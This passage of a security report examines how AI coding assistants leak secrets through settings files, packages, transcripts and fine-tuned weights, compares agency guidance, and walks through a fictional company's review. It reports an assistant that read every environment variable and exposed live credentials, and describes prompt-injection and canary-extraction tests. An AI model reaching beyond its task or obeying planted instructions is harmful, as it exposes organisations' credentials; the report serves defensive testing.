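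The table divides the total further, using the breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Its third row is the total minus the first two rows.

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Secrets | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 | 1,122 files |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 | 509 repositories |
| Shared settings files, agent transcripts and similar | 426 | not given separately |
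| Total | 2,539 | 1,994 repositories |

Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format (636 of the 1,379) or was a password or token next to the address of a public server (743). An AI reviewer also had to agree that it was a secret. Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked, and some may have expired or been replaced before it found them. One organisation that it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

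The counting rule also leaves out passwords for servers that only machines on a company's network can reach, although an intruder who is already on the network can use them. An attacker can also learn from the saved commands which databases, servers and tools a project uses, even when the commands contain no secrets.

The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 Amazon cloud keys. Sixty-three of the owners were organisations, mostly software companies. One file held a database vendor's admin-level cloud key.

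Only about 1.1% of the 104,185 public copies contained a secret, but the risk grows as developers approve more commands. According to Cornelißen, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The secrets also stayed public for a long time. In half of the repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

### How the file got into public repositories

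The local settings file is meant to stay on the developer's machine. When Claude Code first writes it in a git repository, it adds the file to that computer's git ignore list but not to the project's own, so the protection doesn't carry over when the project is copied to another computer. Cornelißen notes that the protection can also fail if the folder becomes a git repository after the file is written. If someone has already committed the file, git continues to track it, and each new approval may go into the next commit.

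Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a Hacker News reply to the findings from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic. He argues that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code sets Git to ignore the ones it creates. But Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code creates the file when a user first gives a standing approval, and the gaps in the protection mean that such a file can also end up in a repository.

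Apiiro believes that Claude itself often commits Claude Code's settings file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. This shows that Claude was involved in those commits, but not whether the agent or the developer decided to include the file. Claude Code's commit instructions warn against including some common credential files but, according to Cornelißen, don't mention the settings file.

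Cherny said Claude Code had not removed secrets in the past and that the team was looking into how to prevent the leak. He recommended secret scanning and auto mode, in which users don't have to maintain lists of permitted commands. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can also ask about a sensitive command and save the answer, Cherny replied "good catch". Anthropic planned to try basic secret scanning and a change to auto mode, but it had given no release date as of 8 November.

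Users had reported the problem much earlier. A bug report from August 2025 closed automatically in January after 60 days without activity. According to Apiiro, three more reports followed, and Anthropic replied to none of the four. ironPeak also describes approving commands with barely a glance and later finding them in a commit, "complete with the secrets".

### Packages, instruction files and transcripts

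The settings file can also leave a company in a software package published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) explains that publishing a project folder can include the file in the package unless the developer explicitly excludes it. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that Lakera, another security company, scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found 428 with the file. Of these files, 33, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is one file in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found on GitHub. The two scans covered different collections and may have counted secrets differently, so they don't show that npm packages are riskier in general.

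Other files can leak secrets whichever agent a team uses. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in the instruction files for coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A common example was a note on how to fix an invalid API key. An ignore list doesn't solve this, because teams usually commit instruction files so that everyone's agent follows the same conventions. Agents also read these files at the start of every session, which puts any key in them into the model's context.

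Transcripts may reveal more than settings files because they can include the contents of files, error messages and the developer's explanations of how a system works. A team could remove every password from a transcript and still publish a good description of its login service. Cornelißen advises teams to treat agents' folders, memory files and handover notes as places where secrets may be stored. To avoid revealing a system's architecture, it is safer to keep transcripts out of repositories altogether.

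### The missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables on the machine and exposed credentials, including live production passwords and personnel-system tokens. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. TechRadar published the article and tagged it with NordLayer, which sells network security, and NordLayer's AI Scout product, so the account may come from that company.

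One incident doesn't show how common this behaviour is. The assistant's admission, quoted in the headline, is also weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a convincing explanation without access to what produced its behaviour.

The model probably chose to read every variable to find one setting, since the agent could have reported the missing file and stopped. But the agent software must have let it read them, and someone had stored live passwords where the agent could reach them. An open model with the same access could do the same, though nobody is known to have repeated this case with one.

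An in-house model would keep the passwords from reaching an outside provider, but it would not protect them if the agent then copied them into a public comment or commit.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives example rules that stop it from reading .env files, where developers often store passwords, and a folder of secrets. Such rules would help against repeated reading of configuration files, but they don't remove passwords that the operating system has already passed to the agent as environment variables. A team can start the agent in a container that receives only the variables the agent needs, with credentials that work only for test systems.

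McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, similarly recommends sandboxes, hooks (checks that run at fixed points regardless of what the model decides) and careful handling of credentials. McDaniel writes for GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, but a team can set up all three without buying its product.

Agent software can also send files out without any decision by the model. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* reports that a researcher found xAI's Grok Build uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had put a canary key and password in a .env file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic. A team can run the same test on any agent before giving it real code.

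### Scanning commits and images

Apiiro ran two popular secret scanners on the 1,122 files in which it had found secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them (50%) and TruffleHog 643 (57%). Together they caught 907 (81%), so a team that uses both will still miss about one file in five of this kind.

The scanners miss these files because a database password inside a shell command can look like an ordinary word, so teams need extra rules that recognise where a password goes in a command. They should run the scan before each commit and again on the server, and include the repository's history. Rejecting any commit that contains the local settings file is simpler, since that file doesn't belong in the repository. The shared settings file needs a scan because teams commit it deliberately. Apiiro found secrets in 298 of 76,011 public copies of the shared file.

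Images are harder to check because ordinary secret scanners don't read the text in them. Software that recognises text in images could find a visible key, but a search for key formats would miss a billing record or an unreleased feature. A company's scanner may also not cover images in an employee's personal account. Glow therefore recommends checking the public accounts of current and former developers. The check should include gists (short files that users share separately from a repository) and releases, whose attached images don't appear in the repository's file list.

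If a scan finds a password or key that has been public, the team should replace it before cleaning up the repository. Deleting the file leaves the password or key in the history and in other people's copies. Apiiro found that 211 forks of 74 repositories still contained the same secrets.

### Stopping an agent from publishing

Scanning a public repository finds a leak only after it has happened. To prevent one, Heaton recommends that a person approve any action that makes something public, such as creating a public repository, publishing a gist or pushing to a personal account. Similarly, GitHub doesn't let its own agents make irreversible changes without human involvement. Its Copilot coding agent, for example, can open pull requests but can't commit directly to a project's default branch.

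Approval prompts can also fail, as ironPeak's experience shows. Developers who see dozens a day stop reading them, and the "don't ask again" option exists to reduce their number. A prompt that appears only when an agent is about to publish something is likely to be rare enough that developers read it. It should show where the material will go and who will be able to see it.

Limiting the agent's credentials is more reliable. A company's GitHub settings don't control what employees do in their personal accounts, so an agent with a developer's full login can get around those settings. The team can instead give the agent a token that works only for the repositories it needs and can't create new ones, and keep the developer's personal login out of the agent's environment. An agent that can't attach a screenshot would then have to leave that step to the developer.

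## What published guidance asks a security review to check

Three of the documents published by security agencies and standards bodies are detailed enough for a team to use in planning a review of its in-house assistant. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) covers models that an organisation gets from another developer and runs on its own machines or in a private cloud. ANSSI and BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, covers the tools that programmers use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents. Together they address most of the leaks described so far, but none recommends testing whether a fine-tuned model repeats private code.

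### Who issued the documents and whom they bind

None of these documents binds an ordinary software company. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote its guidance with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2024) announced it as intended for defence contractors and owners of US national security systems. It applies more widely, but the agencies consider it most useful in "high-threat, high-value environments". Some of its measures, such as requiring two people for access to model weights, may be too expensive for a small company.

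The guidance on agents comes from agencies in the same five countries and is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It includes a disclaimer that readers should not treat it as legal advice. ANSSI and BSI write for managers and developers, and describe their recommendations as baseline suggestions that each company should add to.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a volunteer community with no regulatory power. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) describes as community-driven, ranks risks and suggests countermeasures.

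Voluntary guidance can become an obligation, for example if a customer writes it into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands on users of AI agents to grow and advises companies to keep "defensible records of risk mitigation" (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

### Which documents are current

Both papers from 2024 are still current. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners listed the NSA guidance among their resources in May 2026. The web page for ANSSI (2024), the paper on coding assistants, listed no replacement as of June. But this paper has only a short passage on extensions that can act on a programmer's behalf, so it offers little help with today's coding agents.

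OWASP replaced its 2025 list on 3 August 2026, so the agencies' guidance from May links to an outdated edition. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new list begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (more power to act than an assistant needs), followed by supply chain risks. The eighth entry, "Hidden context exposure", is the closest to leaks of architecture. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, notes that attackers increasingly map a system's logic and tool definitions before they attack. Meiri writes for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI systems.

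NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing guidance that might suit in-house deployments better. Its planned overlays would adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. According to Digital Health Insights, the proposed overlays would cover generative models hosted in-house and coding assistants that act autonomously. NIST has told organisations they may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

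NIST's control overlays for AI are behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft in late 2025. In January 2026, its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set the end of June as the target for the first two volumes. But on 20 October, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper and an outline on predictive AI, such as systems that screen loan applications. The volumes on generative AI and agents come later in the series, which NIST plans to finish in 2027. NIST renamed the project after an executive order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so a team may need to search for both terms. NIST also released a related document, *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), as a preliminary draft.

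### The recommendations side by side

The table leaves out OWASP's list, which is organised by risk, and NIST's unfinished overlays.

| What the team reviews | NSA and partners, 2024 | ANSSI and BSI, 2024 | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | Check the supply chain and checksums; inspect the model in a separate secure zone | Assess how trustworthy the provider is; record which assistants are in use | Use components from trusted sources and keep a register of them |
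| Training data | Protect private data used for fine-tuning; examine an outside model's data sources if available | Check whether the provider trains on the company's inputs | Nothing on protecting a company's own fine-tuning data |
| Server | Require authentication; encrypt traffic; restrict the firewall; install updates | Consider local hosting; no instructions for securing the server | Isolate agents; authenticate their connections; limit request rates |
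| Permissions | Limit access by role or, preferably, by more detailed attributes | Set rules on who may use which tool with which data | Grant the minimum for each task and check it at every request |
| Agent tools | Nothing specific | Limit extensions and audit their effects | Allow only approved tools and versions; require human approval for high-impact actions |
| Logs | Record inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | No requirement to log prompts | Record prompts, tool calls, memory use and decisions |
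| Response to a leak | Be able to block users or cut all incoming connections | No procedure for leaks | Write and test a plan for compromised agents |

A team needs at least two of these documents. The NSA guidance is the most useful for the server and the weights, but it doesn't cover the tools an agent can use. The newer guidance covers tools in detail, but it doesn't rank its more than 100 recommended practices. It assigns them to developers, vendors and operators of agents. A team that combines an open model with open-source agent software does some of the work of all three, so it can't rule out many of the practices as someone else's responsibility.

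### Checking a downloaded model

The NSA and its partners advise, "Do not run models right away in the enterprise environment." They say a team should first inspect the model in a separate secure zone, using approved scanners for malicious code if available.

This would limit the damage from a model whose bundled code steals files when someone loads it. It protects less against the two supply-chain attacks that capture training data, because checksums can't detect a dishonest publisher and scanners missed the malicious code in the Nanjing experiment. Refusing the publisher's bundled code would have stopped the attack in that experiment, but the agencies do not recommend doing so.

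In other recommendations, the agencies assume the model comes from a commercial supplier. They want the model's developer to provide a threat model, which describes the likely attacks on the system, and they advise customers to consider security requirements in contracts. A team that downloads a free model usually has no contract with the publisher, so it can't insist on either.

### Testing a fine-tuned model for memorised code

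The NSA guidance comes closest to covering memorisation. It recommends thorough tests after any modification of a model, which includes fine-tuning. But it specifies tests of robustness, accuracy and vulnerabilities without mentioning training data, so a team could run them all and still approve a model that repeats passwords from that data.

Two of its other measures would make extraction harder. Teams should watch for attempts to elicit data from the model, and the server should return only the data a task requires. The second measure would normally rule out returning token probabilities, which some extraction methods need.

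ANSSI and BSI treat training mainly as something a provider does. They warn that a provider may train on what developers type, and that credentials in public code may end up in training data. They advise companies to read the contract and limit what developers enter, but neither measure helps a company that trains a model on its own repositories. The guidance on agents recommends red teaming (simulated attacks) to test how agents behave, but doesn't cover memorised code.

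The gap probably exists because the agencies treat developers and deployers separately. The NSA guidance is for organisations that run a system someone else developed, and it refers readers to separate guidelines for development. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model both develops and deploys it. NIST's planned volume on adapting generative AI would be an obvious place to cover this case.

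### Who may query the model

All three documents recommend rules on who may use an AI system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want software to check permissions at each request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. They describe the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that a user with few privileges tricks into doing something the user could not do directly. An assistant that searches every repository on behalf of a junior developer has the same weakness.

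Minimum privileges solve this problem for retrieval but not for fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues would forbid people from querying a model trained on files they aren't allowed to open. The agencies don't discuss this case, so a team that fine-tunes on restricted code has to adopt such a rule itself.

### Whether to use an agent on sensitive code

The sharpest disagreement is over sensitive code. ANSSI and BSI suggest that "local hosting of open-source models can prevent the loss of sensitive information", while the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A team working on a private payment service could read the first document as encouragement to use a locally hosted model on its code, and the second as a prohibition on using an agent for the same work.

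Hosting models locally keeps code from reaching a model provider, while restricting tasks limits the harm an agent can do with its tools, wherever the model runs. A team could follow both recommendations by using a local model without tools to explain and complete sensitive code, and using agents only for other work. This would be a major restriction because developers now use agents widely.

The restriction is also hard to apply. The agencies do not define a low-risk task, and the same document recommends human approval for "high stakes actions", which suggests they expect agents to attempt some. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security co-wrote that document, but its *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) takes a more gradual approach, recommending more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. For example, a prototype without sensitive data needs less oversight than an authentication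 tool that handles secrets. These examples concern code an AI tool writes, but a team could use the same scale to decide which repositories an agent may open.

The team has to decide what counts as sensitive. ANSSI and BSI count detailed information about infrastructure and configuration, as well as keys. They mention infrastructure as code, meaning files that define a company's servers and networks. A review that searches only for passwords would pass these files, even though they give an intruder a good description of the company's systems.

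### Logs that keep what they record

The NSA and its partners recommend watching for frequent or repetitive requests, which could reveal some extraction attacks. A team needs records of prompts and responses to investigate such an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents' logs to include tool calls and internal reasoning too.

Such logs would collect source code, internal hostnames and any password an agent came across. The NSA guidance recommends encrypting logs and storing backups that nobody can change. The newer document advises a human review before anyone deletes a log. These are sensible precautions against an intruder who wants to delete evidence, but they also make it difficult to remove a secret that should never have been logged. The team can revoke a password, but a description of the login service would remain in the backup.

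Neither document sets a limit on how long to keep prompts. Adobe, by contrast, advises enabling prompt logging for Ollama only while troubleshooting. A compromise is to record who sent each request, when they sent it, and which files and tools the agent used, but to remove secrets and delete full prompts after a short time. This would leave an investigator with less evidence of what the model disclosed.

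### After a leak

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies concentrate on stopping an attack in progress. They recommend a tested plan to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent, and credentials that expire when a job ends, so that a leaked credential does less harm.

None of the three documents explains what to do about a password that has entered a model's weights. The NSA guidance recommends preparing to return to an earlier version if a model causes problems. That would help if somebody had tampered with the latest version, but not if the earlier version contained the same password. The agencies also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of every release, and those copies would contain the password too. A team therefore needs to revoke the password, and should know which archived models it trained on the affected files.

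### Do teams follow the guidance, and does it work?

No published study appears to have measured how many software teams follow any of these documents, or whether those that do leak less.

The closest figures are about AI governance in general. *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey in which 97% of software teams used AI coding assistants but only 30% had full governance in place. This suggests that most teams would fall short of the agencies' recommendations, although the survey was not specifically about in-house models, and a company can have an AI policy without securing its inference server.

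OWASP has the largest collection of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed 7,714 of them for the new edition, although the ranking is still based on a community vote. The incident data and the vote sometimes gave different results, and prompt injection, the top risk, nearly missed the list, perhaps because victims rarely notice or report it, or because it is less common in practice than experts believe. Incident counts can help a team decide what to check first, but they don't show whether a countermeasure works.

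Nobody has tested a whole set of recommendations on a working software team, but some individual measures have better evidence. Arceo and Narsing's experiments support the advice to check permissions at every request, at least for retrieval. The evidence for written policies and automatic scanners is weaker.

Such a study would be difficult because many leaks go unnoticed, and a team that follows the advice on monitoring will discover more of them. It could therefore report more leaks than a careless team despite having fewer. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by planting canaries in both groups' repositories and counting how many leaked.

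### What review costs

Every check takes time, and AI has already increased the amount of code to review. ANSSI and BSI warn that security teams may have to grow along with developers' output. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about a third of security chiefs still rely on manual review before launch. If the same people also have to approve every model, tool and permission change, developers may wait a long time for an assistant.

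The UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) warns departments that prohibiting or delaying coding assistants risks lost productivity and the use of unapproved tools (shadow IT). Such tools can send private code to an outside server, which an in-house model is meant to prevent. ANSSI and BSI therefore advise companies to offer developers an approved tool, and suggest a locally hosted open model as one option.

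Little data supports this argument. Techzine's *Rapid AI adoption increases risk of shadow IT* describes a Microsoft report in which more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI programming assistants. Microsoft warns that unapproved use is becoming a serious security risk, but it also sells products to control such use. ANSSI and BSI say, citing 2023 research, that some developers bypass security guidelines to use assistants, but they give no percentage. None of these sources compares unapproved use before and after a company introduced stricter reviews. Developers may also turn to outside tools because the approved model is worse, in which case a faster review would make little difference.

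A company can investigate this by counting connections to unapproved model services at its outgoing proxy before and after a new rule takes effect. The count would miss traffic from personal devices and home networks, but a sharp rise would be a reason to reconsider the rule.

The burden of a security check depends partly on how often it interrupts developers. A team inspects a model once per version and sets up authentication once per server, so developers hardly notice these measures, but approval prompts can interrupt them all day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give outgoing network traffic as an example of an action that may need human approval. A coding agent that installs packages and reads documentation could trigger such a prompt many times an hour. A team can avoid most of these prompts by approving a list of destinations in advance and requiring approval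 only for others.

The same agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as experience grows. Developers can then start using an assistant on a few of the less sensitive repositories while the review of the others continues. This gives developers less reason to look for a tool elsewhere.

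## A worked review of one in-house coding assistant

Larkmere is an invented company that sells invoicing software. Its 60 engineers work in 400 repositories. Every engineer may access 340 of these, including three public client libraries on GitHub, but only the 12 engineers on the payments team may access the other 60. Larkmere fine-tuned an open model on all 400 repositories with LoRA and runs it as a coding assistant on a shared inference server. The assistant also searches the internal wiki, and a coding agent that uses the same model can open pull requests.

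The review of this system has seven steps. Most of the testing methods come from published work, but Larkmere and its results are fictional. The pass marks, test sizes and choice of remedies are the author's own judgement.

| Question | Pass mark | Change on failure |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system hold? | Every copy of company data has an owner, a list of readers and a deletion date | Delete the copy or restrict access to it |
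| Who can reach the server? | No answer outside the permitted network, and none inside it without a login | Narrow the firewall rule and add a login |
| Where did the model come from? | Checksums match the developer's, and the model loads without bundled code | Switch to the developer's own release and fine-tune again |
| What can a low-access account learn? | The index returns no forbidden passage, and the model learned from no forbidden file | Enforce permissions in the index and retrain without the restricted files |
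| Can hidden text make the agent contact an outside server? | No request arrives in any run | Limit outgoing traffic to approved addresses |
| What does the agent publish? | No planted password or test image appears outside the places meant for it | Narrow the agent's credentials and scan what it posts |
| Does the model repeat its training data? | Canaries with up to four copies score like canaries the model never saw, and none comes out | Remove secrets and duplicates, retrain and test again |

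### Listing what the system holds

The reviewer follows one request from a developer's editor to the answer and notes every place that keeps a copy. The survey by Jha and colleagues can serve as a checklist. It divides a coding system into six parts: the interface, the context (including the search index and the agent's memory), the model, the tools, the environment where code runs, and the deployment environment. It also lists five boundaries to check. Four separate the agent from the developer, the model, the tools, and outside material such as packages, and the fifth separates the local machine from the cloud.

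Larkmere expected the list to contain the weights, the wiki index, the logs and the saved sessions. The reviewer also finds weights from an earlier fine-tuning run on a drive that every employee can read. Larkmere deletes these older weights before doing anything else. If the reviewer can't examine something, they record it in the findings as a gap, as OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends.

### Reaching the server from outside

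The reviewer first sends a request from an approved machine to confirm that the server is on, because a server that is off would look the same as one that blocks access. They then try the server's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses from a phone's hotspot, the office guest Wi-Fi and a laptop in the sales department.

A request from the hotspot gets no answer, but a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi can list the models. A scan from the internet would have missed this exposure. Larkmere restricts the port to the engineers' VPN and puts the server behind a proxy that requires a login. The reviewer then repeats every attempt, including the one that should succeed.

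### Checking the model's origin

Larkmere's base model is a compressed copy from a Hugging Face account that nobody recognises. Its checksums match the ones on that account's page, which shows only that the download arrived intact. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends a chain of custody, meaning a record of who held and changed a model at each stage. Larkmere has no such record for the compression stage.

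Larkmere downloads the original developer's release, checks on a machine with no credentials that it loads without bundled code, and compresses it in-house. It also discards the weights it fine-tuned from the copy, since fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. This step can't rule out a dishonest developer. The company now has to fine-tune again, and that is a good time to test for memorisation.

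### Testing a low-access account

The reviewer creates an account for a fictional web developer and uses its credentials to query the wiki index without going through the model. OWASP recommends this because a search that returns a forbidden passage has already failed, even if the model then doesn't use it. The reviewer also removes the account's access to an ordinary page and searches for that page again.

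The index returns no payments pages, but the ordinary page stays available until the nightly update. The author would accept a day's delay for most pages, but not for pages that describe unfixed defects. Larkmere moves those pages to a section that the indexing program skips.

The fine-tuned model fails the review before anyone queries it. It was trained on the payments repositories, which 48 of Larkmere's 60 engineers are not allowed to open, so under the rule proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, those 48 cannot use the model. A hundred harmless answers would not change this, because the next one might not be harmless. Larkmere leaves the 60 payments repositories out of the new training run.

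### Planting a harmless instruction

The reviewer edits a wiki page to include a one-sentence instruction for the agent to fetch a blank page from a test server. Larkmere owns the server and the request carries no data, so the test can't leak anything.

The ordinary indexing program has to pick up the page, and the reviewer checks that the search returns it before judging the agent. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the agent never received the text. OWASP recommends this order, and recommends testing with the model, tools and settings that the company uses. It also advises testers to repeat the runs and report a rate, because a model's behaviour varies.

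In 100 runs the agent obeys six times, and all six requests reach the test server. Larkmere then limits the agent's outgoing traffic to an internal package mirror, its own code server and GitHub. To test the limit directly, the reviewer sends the same request by hand from the agent's container. A new warning in the system prompt would take hundreds more runs to evaluate. GitHub has to stay on the list because of the three public libraries, so the agent could still publish something there.

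### Inspecting what the agent commits

This test is based on the leaks that Glow and Apiiro reported. The reviewer copies a repository, puts a fake database password in its configuration and gives the agent 20 ordinary tasks. Some tasks require a database query, and others change a screen so that the agent has a reason to share a screenshot.

Afterwards, the reviewer searches for the password in commits, saved settings, comments and pull request descriptions. They also look for new repositories and gists under every account the agent can use, and open any images.

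The commits contain no secrets, but one pull request description contains the password because the agent quoted the command it had run. A scanner that reads only committed files would have missed this. Larkmere extends its scan to descriptions and comments. It also gives the agent a login that works only for a test database and a GitHub token that can't create repositories.

### Planting canaries in the training data

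*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the canary test that researchers still use. The tester trains a test model, with the same settings as the real one, on data that includes canaries, then compares the probability of each canary with that of similar secrets that were not in the data. Results vary greatly between systems, so Larkmere can't rely on somebody else's. In Google's email completion tool Smart Compose, for example, which was trained on about a billion sequences, Carlini's team inserted some canaries 10,000 times and still couldn't extract them.

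The canaries are code comments such as "maintenance code for depot Alder: 7,3,1,6". Each names a different invented depot and gives it a random four-digit code, one of 10,000 possible. The reviewer writes 80 of these comments and keeps 16 out of the data as controls. The other 64 go into a copy of the training data in four groups of 16, with each comment appearing once in the first group, twice in the second, four times in the third and sixteen times in the fourth.

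The lower levels cover the range in which Salerno and colleagues saw repetition rise fastest. The highest level is a check on the test itself. If the model has not learned even those canaries, that suggests a mistake in the setup. Larkmere trains for one epoch. With three epochs, the model would see even a single copy three times.

The reviewer adds the canaries before Larkmere cleans the data, so the test also covers the cleaning. For example, a program that removes only duplicate files would miss a comment repeated in sixteen different files.

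In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI show how easily the design of such a test can distort its result. They fine-tuned several open models with four-digit canaries and measured exposure, a score that has a maximum of 13.29 for such codes. Three of their findings affect Larkmere's test:

- **Other canaries raise the score.** In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries appeared four times. When some appeared more often, the median for the same level reached the maximum. Larkmere's mixed test may therefore overstate leaks at the lower levels. The author would still use it, because real repositories also mix rare and frequent text, and a false alarm costs less than a missed leak.
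- **Timing matters.** With eight appearances and a constant learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), moving the canaries from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median from 3.68 to 13.29. When the learning rate fell during training, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. Larkmere spreads its canaries evenly and keeps its usual learning-rate schedule.
- **A model can copy a code without memorising it.** When the code appeared in both the input and the expected answer, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the input hid the code, the median reached the maximum by 16. Larkmere trains on plain files, which the researchers did not test, but a file that contains a code twice might have the same effect. The reviewer therefore uses each canary only once per file.

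### Calculating exposure

To score a canary, the reviewer gives the test model the comment up to the colon and calculates the probability of all 10,000 codes. They sort the codes from most to least probable and find the position, or rank, of the real one. Carlini and colleagues define exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank).

Suppose the code for depot Alder, which has two copies in the data, ranks 40th. Its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 40 = 13.29 − 5.32 = 7.97. An attacker who tries codes in the model's order would find it on the 40th attempt, while random guessing takes about 5,000 attempts on average. The model has reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 125, even though it might never write the code.

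A high score can also be luck. If the model has learned nothing about a canary, the canary's code is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so the median exposure is about 1. The chance of landing in the top 40 of 10,000 is 1 in 250. Among 16 such canaries, there is about a 6% chance that at least one does. The reviewer therefore compares whole levels with the controls rather than relying on a single canary.

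These are Larkmere's invented results:

| Copies in the training data | Median exposure | Highest exposure | Codes in the model's most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 1.1 | 4.6 | 0 of 16 |
| One | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0 of 16 |
| Two | 2.2 | 7.97 | 0 of 16 |
| Four | 6.4 | 13.29 | 3 of 16 |
| Sixteen | 13.29 | 13.29 | 15 of 16 |

Larkmere fails the test at four copies, and its scores at two copies look suspicious. It then removes repeated passages as well as repeated files, scans for secrets again, and trains another test model with new codes.

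A real API key has too many possible values to score every one. For longer codes, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the real code with 19,999 random alternatives, which caps exposure at log₂ 20,000, or 14.29. A canary that ranks first among these 20,000 may still rank far from first among all possible codes.

### Querying for the canaries

A canary can have high exposure and still be missed by an extraction test. In one example from Carlini and colleagues, a nine-digit canary had the highest probability of all possible numbers. But the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so choosing the most likely digit at each step would have missed it.

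Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count how many tries an attacker needs when the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. If one query produces the secret with probability q, then n queries produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To succeed with probability p, the attacker needs

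n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

One training passage in their study had a 16.2% chance of appearing in an answer, although the model's most likely answer never contained it. By this formula, 17 queries would give an attacker a 95% chance of obtaining it. The reviewer can calculate q without sending all these queries by multiplying the probabilities of the secret's tokens.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that an operator could limit the number of queries to fewer than an attacker needs. A secret with q = 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries to extract. At 200 a day, an intruder with one stolen account would need 15 days. A daily limit therefore gives Larkmere time to notice but does not stop a patient attacker.

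Four-digit codes are too short for a test with repeated queries. Someone who guesses 300 times at random has a 3% chance of hitting a particular code, so they might guess a few of the 64 canaries by luck. The reviewer therefore tests extraction with long fake keys in the same format as Larkmere's real ones.

### What a clean result proves

After the cleanup, the reviewer trains another test model on data that contains 300 different fake keys, each in one file. They give the model the code that comes before each key and ask for the most likely continuation, but the model doesn't output any of the keys.

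If the model returned a share p of such keys, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. With 95% confidence, the true share is therefore below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends this shortcut for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that seeing no cases does not prove a drug harmless.

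If the training data held 500 real keys, a model that leaks just under 1% of them could still return four. Showing that it leaks less than 0.1% would take about 3,000 fake keys.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking for the most likely continuation of the same prompt 300 times counts as one trial, because the answer is normally the same each time. Even 300 different keys in one model share a training run, so the author would repeat the test with the files in another order.

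Above all, the bound applies only to this attack on this kind of key. It does not cover keys that occur in several files, attackers who send repeated queries, or a request that a dishonest supplier has built into the base model. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise warn that failing to recover a code with one set of queries does not rule out recovering it with another.

The same calculation applies to hidden instructions. If the agent ignored the planted sentence in all 300 runs, it could still follow such instructions close to 1% of the time. At that rate, a malicious page has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 sessions. With 60 engineers, a popular wiki page could reach 69 sessions in a day or two.

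### Comparing three redesigns

The changes so far keep Larkmere's basic design. Larger changes could each remove a whole type of leak, but they all have drawbacks for the engineers.

| Redesign | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Private code and keys in the weights | Leaks through the server, the wiki index and the agent | Worse answers about Larkmere's own code |
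| One model per access group | Leaks of payments code to other engineers through the weights | Leaks within a group, including to a stolen account | Separate training and testing for each group |
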